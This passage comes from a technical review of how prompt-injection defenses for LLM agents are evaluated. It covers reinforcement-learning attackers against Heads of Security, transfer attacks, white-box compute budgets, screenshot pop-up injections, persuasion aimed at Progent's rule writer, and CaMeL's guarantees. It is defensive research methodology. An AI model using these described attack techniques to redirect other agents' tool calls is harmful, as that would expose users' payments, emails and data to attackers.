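The 1% is for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B. That model was already trained to resist injections, and static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time anyway, so the low rate is mostly due to the model rather than Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defenses added no robustness, which fits the results for three of the four models. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a large difference for 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

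None of the twelve defenses changes attention or layers while the model runs. Circuit Breakers comes closest, since it trains the model to disrupt internal representations of harmful content, but the result is an ordinary model with new weights. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses* (NAACL 2025) bypassed all eight agent defenses it tested, with success rates above 50%, but those defenses don't change the model's computation either. The ten defenses in AutoDojo work on prompts, filters or permissions, apart from any training already built into the models.

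These studies are therefore good evidence that static tests overstate robustness, but only indirect evidence about internal-modulation defenses. In their developers' evaluations, Heads of Security was tested against attacks like these, but LaSM, ICON and ARGUS were not.

### RL-Hammer against Heads of Security

Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer to train a separate attacker against each of four targets: undefended GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign, GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security, and the commercial model GPT-5.6-Luna. Each attacker started as Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 310 InjecAgent goals, writing eight candidate injections per goal. Training also used an easier second target, usually undefended GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, which makes the model reason less before acting. They then used each attacker to write injections for 100 new goals and replayed these against every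 model. An attack succeeded if the agent's first tool call used the attacker's tool.

At medium reasoning effort, where InjecAgent's own static attacks never succeeded, the results were:

| Attacker trained against | Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 89% | 46% | 3% |
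| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The attacker trained directly against Heads of Security reached 3%. One that had never encountered the gates reached 10%, and even the attacker trained on the undefended model did slightly better than the direct one. Direct training should give an attacker an advantage, so its lower score suggests that the training went badly.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direct attacker received too few rewards to learn much. It succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained against SecAlign. If every candidate had a 3.2% chance, all eight in a group would fail about 77% of the time (0.968⁸), and the attacker would learn nothing from the gated model in those groups. The true share of such groups is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on the easier goals. The second target can't have helped much once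 the attacker was succeeding against it 98.4% of the time, since nearly every candidate earned the same reward from it.

Results at low reasoning effort support this explanation. The gated model was easier to attack there, so the direct attacker had more successes to learn from:

| Attacker trained against | Effort during training | Success during training | Gated model at low effort | Gated model at medium effort |
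|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Low | 100.0% | 11% | 0% |
| With SecAlign | Low | 95.0% | 26% | 9% |
| With Heads of Security | Low | 40.0% | 36% | 4% |
| Undefended | Medium | 93.7% | 13% | 5% |
| With SecAlign | Medium | 80.2% | 27% | 10% |
| With Heads of Security | Medium | 3.2% | 8% | 3% |

When its training succeeded 40.0% of the time, the direct attacker became the strongest against the gated model at low effort, succeeding in 36% of attacks. An operator who runs the agent at low effort to save money should use this figure rather than the headline 10%.

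The attacker that reached 36% reached only 4% at medium effort. More reasoning may help the gated model resist, or the attacker may have learned tricks that work only at low effort. Nobody can tell which until an attacker is trained successfully at medium effort. Researchers could try continuing to train the SecAlign attacker, which already reaches 10%, against the gated model, or they could start training at low effort and raise it gradually. PISmith's changes were designed for this problem, but on InjecAgent they have so far been tried only on models that RL-Hammer could already beat.

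The comparison with GPT-5.6-Luna has the same weakness. Shilov and colleagues point out that the attacker trained on Luna reached 36% against Luna at medium effort, well above the 10% for Heads of Security. But that attacker had trained successfully, with a 40.2% success rate in training. At low effort, where both direct attackers had training success of about 40%, they reached 40% against Luna and 36% against Heads of Security, which is too close to tell which one resists attack better.

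On Llama-3.3-70B, no attacker exceeded a 1% success rate against Heads of Security. The direct attacker never succeeded during training, so its 0% result is very weak evidence that the defense works. Training is also unpredictable, as two runs against SecAlign on the same model ended with training success rates of 53.6% and 87.2%. Shilov and colleagues calculated their error margins by repeating the evaluation, not the training, so the margins don't include this variation.

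Even so, Heads of Security did much better than SecAlign. At medium effort, the highest attack success rates were 10% against Heads of Security and 85% against SecAlign. At low effort, they were 36% and 82%. The gates make black-box attacks harder, but 10% is best read as a lower bound on a capable attacker's success rate.

### How to run a transfer test

Replaying attacks built on other models takes little effort once the attacks exist, and it can show that a direct attack failed, as it did here. The most important choice is which source models to use.

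The undefended base model is a good first source for transfer attacks because it shares nearly all of its computation with the defended model and is the easiest to attack. Versions of the base model with other defenses are often better sources, since an injection that gets past SecAlign, for example, has already overcome one defense. Models from other families are also useful, in case attacks developed on the base model depend on features specific to it.

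The public contest strongly supports using hard targets as sources. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants could reuse attacks across models, which may exaggerate the transfer, but the difference between strong and weak sources is very large.

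When replaying the attacks, the tester should keep the user's request, the tools and the source labels the same, and repeat the test at each reasoning setting the operator might use. The tester should also include attacks that narrowly failed on the source model. Each attack should be rerun on its source model as well, because many attacks from the contest failed the second time even there. Without that baseline, a tester could mistake an unreliable attack for a successful defense.

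A full table of results should show the direct attack next to the transferred ones. If a transferred attack succeeds more often than the direct one, the direct attack needs more work before anyone relies on it. Counting the goals that at least one attacker achieved is also useful. For Heads of Security at medium effort, the four attackers reached 5%, 10%, 3% and 2%. Someone who could use all four would succeed on between 10% and 20% of goals, depending on how much the successes overlap.

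### Why low transfer does not show robustness

Shilov and colleagues also replayed attacks against models that were not used in the training. These three attackers had trained at low effort. The results below are for medium effort, except for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which have no effort setting.

| Model attacked | Attacker trained on undefended GPT-OSS-20B | Trained with SecAlign | Trained with Heads of Security |
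|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 43% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 91% | 74% |

The same 100 injections succeeded 91% of the time on one model and never on another. A developer who tested only Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 would have seen every injection fail, even with no defense added.

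A perfect score might mean that the model is robust, or only that these injections were poorly suited to it. No attacker trained on another model exceeded a 6% success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna at medium effort, but the attacker trained on Luna itself reached 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every transferred attack in the table, but people in the public contest broke it in 1.3% of their attempts, on different tasks. Results also vary with effort. All three attackers scored 0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at medium effort, but up to 45% at low effort.

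High transfer is much more informative than low transfer. If injections written for another model succeed against a defended agent, the defense has failed without the attacker adapting to it. If they fail, the tester still has to attack the agent directly.

### Transfer between models that read images

Images altered pixel by pixel seem to transfer between models less easily than text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimized images to make models answer harmful requests, using more than 40 open models that read images and text. The images worked on the models used to make them, including when the researchers optimized against several models at once, but had little or no effect on others, even those that shared a vision component or language model with the ones attacked. Transfer partly succeeded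 only between nearly identical models, such as two training stages of the same one, and it improved when the researchers attacked a larger group of models very similar to the target.

Those images were jailbreaks rather than instructions planted for an agent, but the result helps in designing tests of LaSM and ARGUS. Altered screenshots built against an unrelated model would probably seldom succeed, whether or not the defense worked. Screenshots built against the undefended base model would make a much better test, because LaSM only rescales some of that model's layers, and ARGUS leaves it unchanged until the detector fires. A tester could also build the images against several LaSM versions with different layer ranges and scaling factors, which would approximate an attacker who knows the method but not the settings.

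Attackers can also put instructions in a screenshot as text that people can read. In the contest's computer-use scenarios, they placed instructions in sidebars, advertisements and other parts of a page, and 3.13% of attempts succeeded. These attacks depend on the meaning of the words rather than on exact pixel values, so there is less reason to expect them to stop working on another model. A test of a screen agent needs both kinds of attack, since a defended agent could resist altered pixels and still obey a plainly worded pop-up.

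## Scoring the tests

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the tester scores it badly. The tester decides what counts as a success, how long the attacker may keep trying, which cases to include, and how to treat an agent that has stopped working. Different choices would make some of the results for defenses that change attention or layers look quite different.

### What counts as a success

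In their tests of LaSM, which rescales some of a model's layers, Yan and colleagues count the defense as successful only if the agent closes the pop-up. Any other action is a failure, even if the agent ignores the pop-up and carries on with its task. In the earlier study of pop-ups, Zhang and colleagues instead counted how often the agent clicked them. Counting closed pop-ups and counting harmful clicks can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose each agent sees 100 pop-ups:

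| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the close icon | 20 | 60 |
| Clicks the attacker's button | 5 | 40 |
| Carries on with the task | 75 | 0 |

Agent B is three times as good as agent A by LaSM's measure, but it obeys the attacker eight times as often. The measure makes more sense when a pop-up covers the whole screen and the agent can't work around it, but some of the pop-ups in these tests were the size of a small button.

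Every image in LaSM's single-screenshot tests contained a pop-up, and closing it was always the right answer. An agent that clicked any close icon it could find, without reading anything else, would score 100%. The outputs contain a hint of such a habit. In the test with 12 pop-up styles, the model had to name a button, and the prompt listed the close icon first among its four examples. When Yan and colleagues scaled Qwen2-VL-7B's layers far too strongly, one output they show just repeated the close icon's label and part of the prompt. Success rates at these extreme settings were low, so this copying was rarely scored as correct. Copying also can't explain the large improvement for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which had to give the icon's position on the screen, but a habit of finding and clicking close icons could.

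A better test would use the fact that the attacker draws the whole pop-up, including the close icon. The tester could prepare equal numbers of three kinds of screen:

- pop-ups with a close icon that works
- pop-ups with a close icon that carries out the attacker's action, so that the safe choice is to leave it alone
- legitimate dialogs, such as a login or a prompt to save a file, that the agent needs to complete

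An agent that always clicks the close icon would get only the first kind of screen right and score 33%. LaSM's criterion would raise that score to 67% by counting the agent's clicks on the attacker's icons as successes. If LaSM directs attention to the user's task, the protected agent should score much higher than 33%. Yan and colleagues say that LaSM handled legitimate dialogs correctly in complete tasks, but they give no separate figures.

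Finishing a whole task by habit is harder than closing a pop-up by habit. When the pop-up was in the middle of the screen, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B closed 96 of 224 pop-ups with LaSM and 76 without it, but finished only seven more tasks with LaSM (79 versus 72).

### Agents too broken to attack

An agent that can't call tools can't make the attacker's tool call either. Shilov and colleagues found an extreme case when they re-ran SecAlign's own version of the InjecAgent test on Llama-3.3-70B. In this version, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls as plain text, and a program tries to read them. SecAlign, the fine-tuning defense, gave invalid outputs in 90% to 95% of the 100 held-out cases, depending on the settings, and the scoring counted these as failed attacks. One setting gave these results:

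| | Undefended | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 46 | 1 |
| Valid output, attack failed | 37 | 4 |
| Invalid output | 17 | 95 |
| ASR over all cases | 46% | 1% |
| ASR over valid outputs | 55% | 20% |

Only five of the 100 outputs were valid, and one of those five was a successful attack. The ASR is therefore 1% of all outputs or 20% of valid ones, and neither figure is reliable. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, so this test provides very little evidence about whether SecAlign resists injections. When Shilov and colleagues used the model's native format for tool calls, the ASR was 5% with SecAlign and 16% without it, so the defense did help there.

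Most of the invalid outputs repeated the user's earlier tool call. SecAlign gave invalid outputs in at least 90% of cases even when the tool definitions were in the user's part of the input. The problem therefore doesn't seem to come only from the test's format, which could put those definitions in the part that SecAlign learns to distrust.

ASIDE's perfect ASR on AgentDojo is misleading too, because the agent could barely use its tools. In one task without an attack, the agent said it was fetching the user's to-do list but never called the tool. Tests that need no tools give a better idea of ASIDE's robustness. ASIDE reduced the ASR from 38.8% to 33.9% on TensorTrust, a set of text attacks from an online game, and from 71.3% to 8.7% on another text test. ASIDE offers some protection, but much less than its perfect score on the agent tasks suggests.

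A defense can easily lower an agent's ASR by damaging the agent. When Shilov and colleagues trained SecAlign on GPT-OSS-20B at their highest learning rate, its AgentDojo ASR was 0.00%, but its utility under attack was only 4.9%. A tester should therefore report the ASR along with the utility with and without an attack and the share of outputs that are valid. If an attack requires a valid tool call, the ASR can't exceed that share, so a model with only 9% valid outputs can't have an ASR above 9%, however vulnerable it is.

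The RL-Hammer tests of Heads of Security also count a response without a tool call as a failed attack, and Shilov and colleagues don't report a valid-output rate alongside the 10% result. Broken tool use probably doesn't explain that result, since the same model completed most of its AgentDojo tasks under attack, but the valid-output rate would show whether it does.

Utility scores can also be too high. On LLMail-Inject, a language model judged whether the agent had summarized every relevant email, and it accepted a summary even inside a made-up tool call. SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B could therefore score well there despite making many unrequested tool calls.

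### How much computation the attacker gets

In the white-box tests of Heads of Security on GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker could spend up to 10¹⁷ operations on each case. A data-center accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The whole budget would then take

10¹⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 250 seconds

or about four minutes. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an attacker would pay about 21 cents. The compute needed to break half the cases converts in the same way:

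| | Undefended | With Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 55 seconds | 150 seconds |
| InjecAgent | 22 seconds | 75 seconds |

The gates roughly triple the computation an attack needs, but someone trying to redirect a payment would be unlikely to give up over an extra minute or two. Real searches run more slowly than this calculation assumes because they rarely keep a chip fully busy. Even at a tenth of the speed, the 150 seconds would become only 25 minutes. Larger models take more computation to attack, and the budget for each case on Llama-3.3-70B works out to about three and a half hours.

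Developing the attack took more compute. The 50 rounds of improvement used six cases each, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 21 hours on the same chip. This doesn't include running the AI model that wrote the attacks. But an attacker only has to develop the method once and can then reuse it on new cases.

To deter a determined attacker through delay alone, a defense would have to slow attacks by far more than a factor of three. Multiplying the undefended AgentDojo time by a thousand gives about 15 hours, which is still feasible, and multiplying it by a million gives 1.7 years.

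Testers should plot ASR against compute, because the result at a single budget can make a defense look stronger or weaker than it is. On InjecAgent, an attack stopped at 10¹⁶ operations would have broken more than half the undefended cases and fewer than half the gated ones. At 10¹⁷ operations, the rates were 95% without the gates and 90% with them, so the gates would seem almost useless. A curve shows that the gates increase the compute an attack needs but don't prevent it.

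### How many cases are enough

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 cases, the bound is about 3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the same formula, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The bound accounts only for chance in sampling the cases. If the attack is weak, even a million failures wouldn't show whether a stronger attack would fail too.

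Twenty cases per defense are too few to tell which of two similar defenses is better. On Llama-3.3-70B, the white-box attack broke 7 of 20 cases with Heads of Security and 6 of 20 with SecAlign. Two equally good defenses, each tested on its own 20 cases, would differ by at least one case nearly nine times out of ten. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points in favor of Heads of Security to 34 in favor of SecAlign. If the true rates were 35% and 30%, a tester would need about 1,400 cases per defense to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both defenses on the same cases can reduce that number, but not to 20.

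Running the same cases again doesn't make up for having too few of them. Shilov and colleagues ran the strongest RL-Hammer attacks on Heads of Security five times and report an attack success rate of 10.0%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. All five runs used the same 100 goals, so the standard error measures only the variation between runs. A different set of goals could change the result much more. Treating the result as 10 successes in 100 attempts gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%.

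Cases that share a task also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. The 100 AgentDojo cases in the white-box test combine only 20 attacker goals with 40 user tasks. If one goal is unusually easy, the attack will succeed in several cases together. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single cases when calculating the interval. Only 6 of the 100 cases involve travel, so a tester can learn almost nothing about a travel agent from the overall rate.

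### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defense has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts aren't independent if the same weakness or strength affects all of them. Suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks are vulnerable to every attempt and the other 99% to none. The ASR is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. A single-attempt test can't distinguish this agent from one whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success, which would have an ASR of 63% after 100 attempts. If attackers learn from their failures, their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first, so assuming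 independence would underestimate the ASR over many attempts.

Anthropic has published success rates for repeated attempts on several of its models, so the formula can be checked against them. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

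| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attempts were independent, the success rate against Opus 4.6 would have passed 78.6% after only eight. Even so, the single-attempt rates are far below what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly. Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed.

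For Fable 5.1, the system card gives rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15. These figures average over different uses. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% when the model operated a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. The figures also measure the whole product, including safety classifiers that passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

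The attacks in this benchmark were a fixed set of 1,804 that had worked well across several models. Fifteen attempts therefore means fifteen attacks from that set, which is easier to resist than one person adjusting an attack fifteen times. The score also depends on the set used. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark and 4.8% on the newer one, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and separately tests coding and screen use with attackers that refine their attempts.

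The company also considers many attempts per scenario generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know the exact setup and each attempt increases the risk of detection. This is reasonable for an attack on one closely watched agent. But the system card points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, which gives a thousand tries with only one email to each recipient. These tries are far from independent, because the text and the model are the same each time. An email that works once may well work on many of the agents that read it.

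A tester should report attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on each scenario, and explain what counts as an attempt, because rerunning the same text, trying new texts and learning from each failure are increasingly demanding tests even when the number of attempts is the same.

### How choosing settings and cases biases the result

Developers who try many settings and report the best one will usually overstate how well it works. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings on 200 images each, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. Chance would typically move each result about 3.5 points up or down. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 57% on average, but that setting would average 50% on new images.

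This kind of luck may bias LaSM's main result for Qwen2-VL-7B, but it is far too small to explain an improvement of more than 75 points. The larger risk is that the chosen layers suit those particular pop-ups. With the same settings, success was lower in the test with 12 other styles, although the agent also gave its answers in a different form in that test. The remedy is to choose the layers and strength on one set of attacks, then test once on attacks of a different style.

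Attackers don't have to follow this rule for each case, because someone with a copy of the agent can try many attacks and use whichever works. An operator has to choose one configuration before any attack arrives.

Choosing which cases to keep can also bias a result. LaSM's full-task test used only tasks that the undefended agent could finish, so that agent's success rate without pop-ups is 100% by construction, and LaSM could only match or lower it. The tasks were also only about three steps long, so the results may not carry over to longer ones.

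In the white-box test of Heads of Security, the selection probably worked against the defense. Leaving out the cases in which a fixed attack had worked removed 246 of 921 AgentDojo cases, and in about 219 of those the attack had beaten the undefended model, judging by its ASR. An invented example shows the effect on a comparison:

| | Cases | Undefended model broken | Defended model broken |
|---|---|---|---|
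| Fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Fixed attack had failed on both models | 76 | 60 | 45 |
| All cases | 100 | 84 (84%) | 51 (51%) |

Across all the cases, the defense lowers the ASR by 33 points. If the tester keeps only the 76 cases in the second row, the rates become 79% and 59%, and the benefit shrinks to 20 points. A filter can also make a defense look better than it is, for instance if the tester removes only the cases in which a fixed attack beat the defended model.

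Shilov and colleagues then narrowed the remaining 675 cases to 187, keeping those that fit in memory and had a goal the attacker could reach with one tool call. Goals that need several calls may be harder, so the final rates may not apply to AgentDojo as a whole. When resources allow, the fairest approach is to draw cases at random from the full set and count a case as broken if either the fixed or the optimized attack succeeds.

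## What a robustness claim must state

The attacker's knowledge, the budget, the scoring and the choice of cases can each change a reported success rate by tens of percentage points. If developers say only that a defense is robust, readers have to guess all four. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists what to test and report, but warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not.

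### The attacker and the protected actions

A robustness claim must state its threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, readers can't tell which experiment would disprove the claim. For example, ICON's "adaptive" attacks were adapted to the user's task, not to ICON, and a stated threat model would have kept readers from confusing the two.

The threat model should list anything the defender keeps secret. Under the 2019 guide, a secret is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A new random number drawn for each input meets both conditions. For an agent, the threat model should also specify which text or images the attacker controls and whether the attacker sees the agent's replies.

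A robustness claim should name the actions that the defense prevents and explain how testers detected them. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, describes the usual method, in which a program inspects the agent's tool calls or the state of its environment. Naming the actions keeps developers from presenting an easily measured result as evidence of protection against real harm. For example, the attacker in the tests of ARGUS wanted a random string printed, so those tests support a claim about answers to questions but not about payments or emails.

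### The settings and the attacks

A result applies only to the configuration tested: the model, the layers or gates changed, the source labels, any detector threshold and the reasoning effort. Reporting it prevents a developer from testing strict settings and then deploying looser ones. It also shows where a method can't be used. Shilov and colleagues note that their attention gates don't work directly in models with linear attention, because these models don't calculate a separate weight for each token.

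For every attack, the claim should state what the attacker changed in response to the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good example. Its adaptive attack uses a language model with a separate prompt for each defense, and the paper reports three runs on each of 180 pages. It also states that the pages come from ten websites with one user task each, so readers can see that the 540 runs cover only ten tasks.

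For defenses that adjust their own computation to each input, Croce and colleagues added six steps to the 2019 checklist:

1. Transfer attacks from the underlying model, including attempts that narrowly failed there.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defended model is more robust than the underlying one.
3. Run strong gradient attacks on the whole defense.
4. If the gradients fail, try several stand-ins for them.
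5. Average over any randomness, or fix it during the attack.
6. Design an attack for this particular defense, and check that it beats the general ones.

ICON and ARGUS both need these steps, because they change the model's computation only when a detector fires.

The 2019 guide also recommends counting a case as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, since a real attacker can try them all.

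### The budget, the baseline and the costs

If a claim doesn't state the attack budget, a developer can present a defense that survived a short attack as one that survives any attack. The 2019 guide suggests doubling the number of attack steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising.

Attacking the undefended model with equal effort provides a baseline for measuring how much of the result comes from the defense. A simple alternative, such as the one-line prompt that did better than LaSM, is a useful second baseline.

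Utility figures help readers spot a defense that works by damaging the agent, but counting completed tasks can miss some of the damage. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* describes a test with 252 agent scenarios, including tasks such as copying a paragraph exactly. The testers added instructions to the text, which a good agent should copy but not obey. They recorded separately whether the agent obeyed the instruction, handled it as text or left it out, and whether it told the user about the omission. An agent that silently deletes suspicious sentences would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but would give its user an altered document. Defenses that suppress attention to untrusted text should be tested this way.

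Sample sizes and error margins help readers avoid ranking defenses on differences that are due to chance. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), most conditions had 90 cases. The paper estimates that reliably detecting the observed differences would take 56 to 389 cases per group. It tested one filter on 45 cases and treats those results as only a rough indication.

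Released code and weights let other people check the claim. The team that re-tested the 2018 image defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. According to the 2019 guide, developers should release the exact model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defense. Nasr and colleagues also recommend letting people try attacks by hand, since human attackers often find attacks that automated methods miss.

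### An adaptive protocol and the Progent test

Some defenses leave the model alone and restrict its actions instead. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, propose a protocol for testing them. The team works at LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind. The attacker in the protocol knows the defense's rules and tries to:

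- optimize the planted text against the running defense
- make untrusted text look trusted
- persuade the user to approve a harmful action
- find side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak

The tester should report the attack success rate (ASR), how well the agent still does its tasks, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computation the defense needs. A test of Heads of Security should include attempts to make untrusted text look trusted, because the defense's gates depend on the source labels.

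Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading tool outputs. The team aimed its attack at that model, with planted text that described the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already approved. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served as both the agent and the rule writer. The results are averages over three runs on the AgentDojo benchmark:

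| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced the mean ASR sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the mild wording meant to persuade the rule writer also made the agent less likely to act. If so, the attack was weak, and its failure is little evidence that Progent is robust. The Slack test also had only 40 cases per run, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to fewer than three cases. The workspace test can't show whether Progent helps, because the undefended agent never obeyed the attacker there.

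Progent also had costs. Mean utility fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The team acknowledges the study's main limits. It tested one defense with one weak model and one handwritten attack, and it tried neither a gradient attack nor an attack confined to actions the rules already allow. The second omission seems the most urgent to fix, because an attacker who can misuse a permitted action doesn't need to loosen any rule. Progent's developers had reported ASRs of about 0.5% to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, so two teams have now failed to break Progent by targeting the rule writer. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to attack than detectors, but doesn't prove it.

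### Two published claims, rewritten

In their introduction, Yan and colleagues write that LaSM "maintains a defense success rate exceeding 95% for every variant" of pop-up tested. Their results table supports neither this claim nor the 100% that they report for LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B. For their main model, the strongest claim that the evidence supports is roughly this:

Qwen2-VL-7B closed about two-thirds of pop-ups in 12 fixed styles with layers 7 to 18 scaled by 1.1, compared with less than a fifth without scaling. A one-line prompt did better on the same images. No attacker adapted the pop-ups to the scaled model.

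The new version doesn't describe LaSM as robust, because LaSM wasn't tested against attackers who adapted to it. It also refers to closing pop-ups rather than resisting attacks, because the tests didn't separate harmful clicks from harmless ones.

Shilov and colleagues claim that Heads of Security offers "greater robustness to adaptive attacks" than SecAlign and ASIDE. For SecAlign, the evidence supports the comparison, but readers also need to know how robust the defended model is:

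On GPT-OSS-20B, the gates roughly tripled the computation that an attacker with full access needed to break half the test cases, but the attacker still broke at least half within 10¹⁷ operations per case. Attackers limited to queries succeeded in at most 10% of cases at medium reasoning effort, compared with 85% against SecAlign. The 10% is probably too low, because training an attacker directly against the gates at medium effort largely failed. The gates gave less protection at low effort. On Llama-3.3-70B, they also cut the number of completed AgentDyn tasks by nearly half.

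Shilov and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a capable attacker might still succeed. That caveat should appear next to the headline result.

### Three kinds of claim

Developers can claim that a defense raises the attacker's cost, that it resists a stated attacker up to a stated budget, or that it guarantees a property by design. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence required | What would refute it |
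|---|---|---|
| Raises the attacker's cost | Success rates at many budgets, with attacks tuned separately to the defended and undefended models | An attack that costs about the same on both |
| Resists a stated attacker up to a stated budget | A low success rate after a serious adaptive search that uses the whole budget | A higher success rate within the same budget |
| Guarantees a property by design | A proof or argument that covers every input, and a check that the software matches it | One counterexample, at any budget |

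The white-box results for Heads of Security support a claim about how much effort an attack takes. Its black-box results give some support to a claim of resistance, but that claim must be limited to the particular attackers that Shilov and colleagues managed to train. The Progent test supports a claim of resistance to one handwritten attack. None of these tests could establish a guarantee because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, the best result an evaluation can give is a failure to break the defense.

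### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL, a 2025 system, is designed to provide a guarantee. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains how it splits an agent into two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a Python program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can't change the program. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks both before each tool call.

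Suppose a user asks for a list of the meetings mentioned in this week's email. The program fetches the emails, has the quarantined model extract the meetings, and displays the list. An instruction in an email to forward an invoice can't add a forwarding step, because the planning model never reads the email.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, with no successful injections within its threat model. The undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

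The guarantee doesn't cover everything an attacker might want:

- **Misleading text.** A planted sentence in a hotel review could bias the quarantined model's summary in that hotel's favor. No tool call changes, so the guarantee holds even though the user gets bad advice. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem.
- **Actions that depend on outside data.** If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the payment, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them.
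- **Side channels.** CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.
- **Wrong labels.** Like Heads of Security, CaMeL trusts anything the user pastes into the request.

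A robustness claim for CaMeL should say that it protects the planned sequence of actions from being changed by untrusted text. Calling CaMeL "secure against prompt injection" would be too broad.

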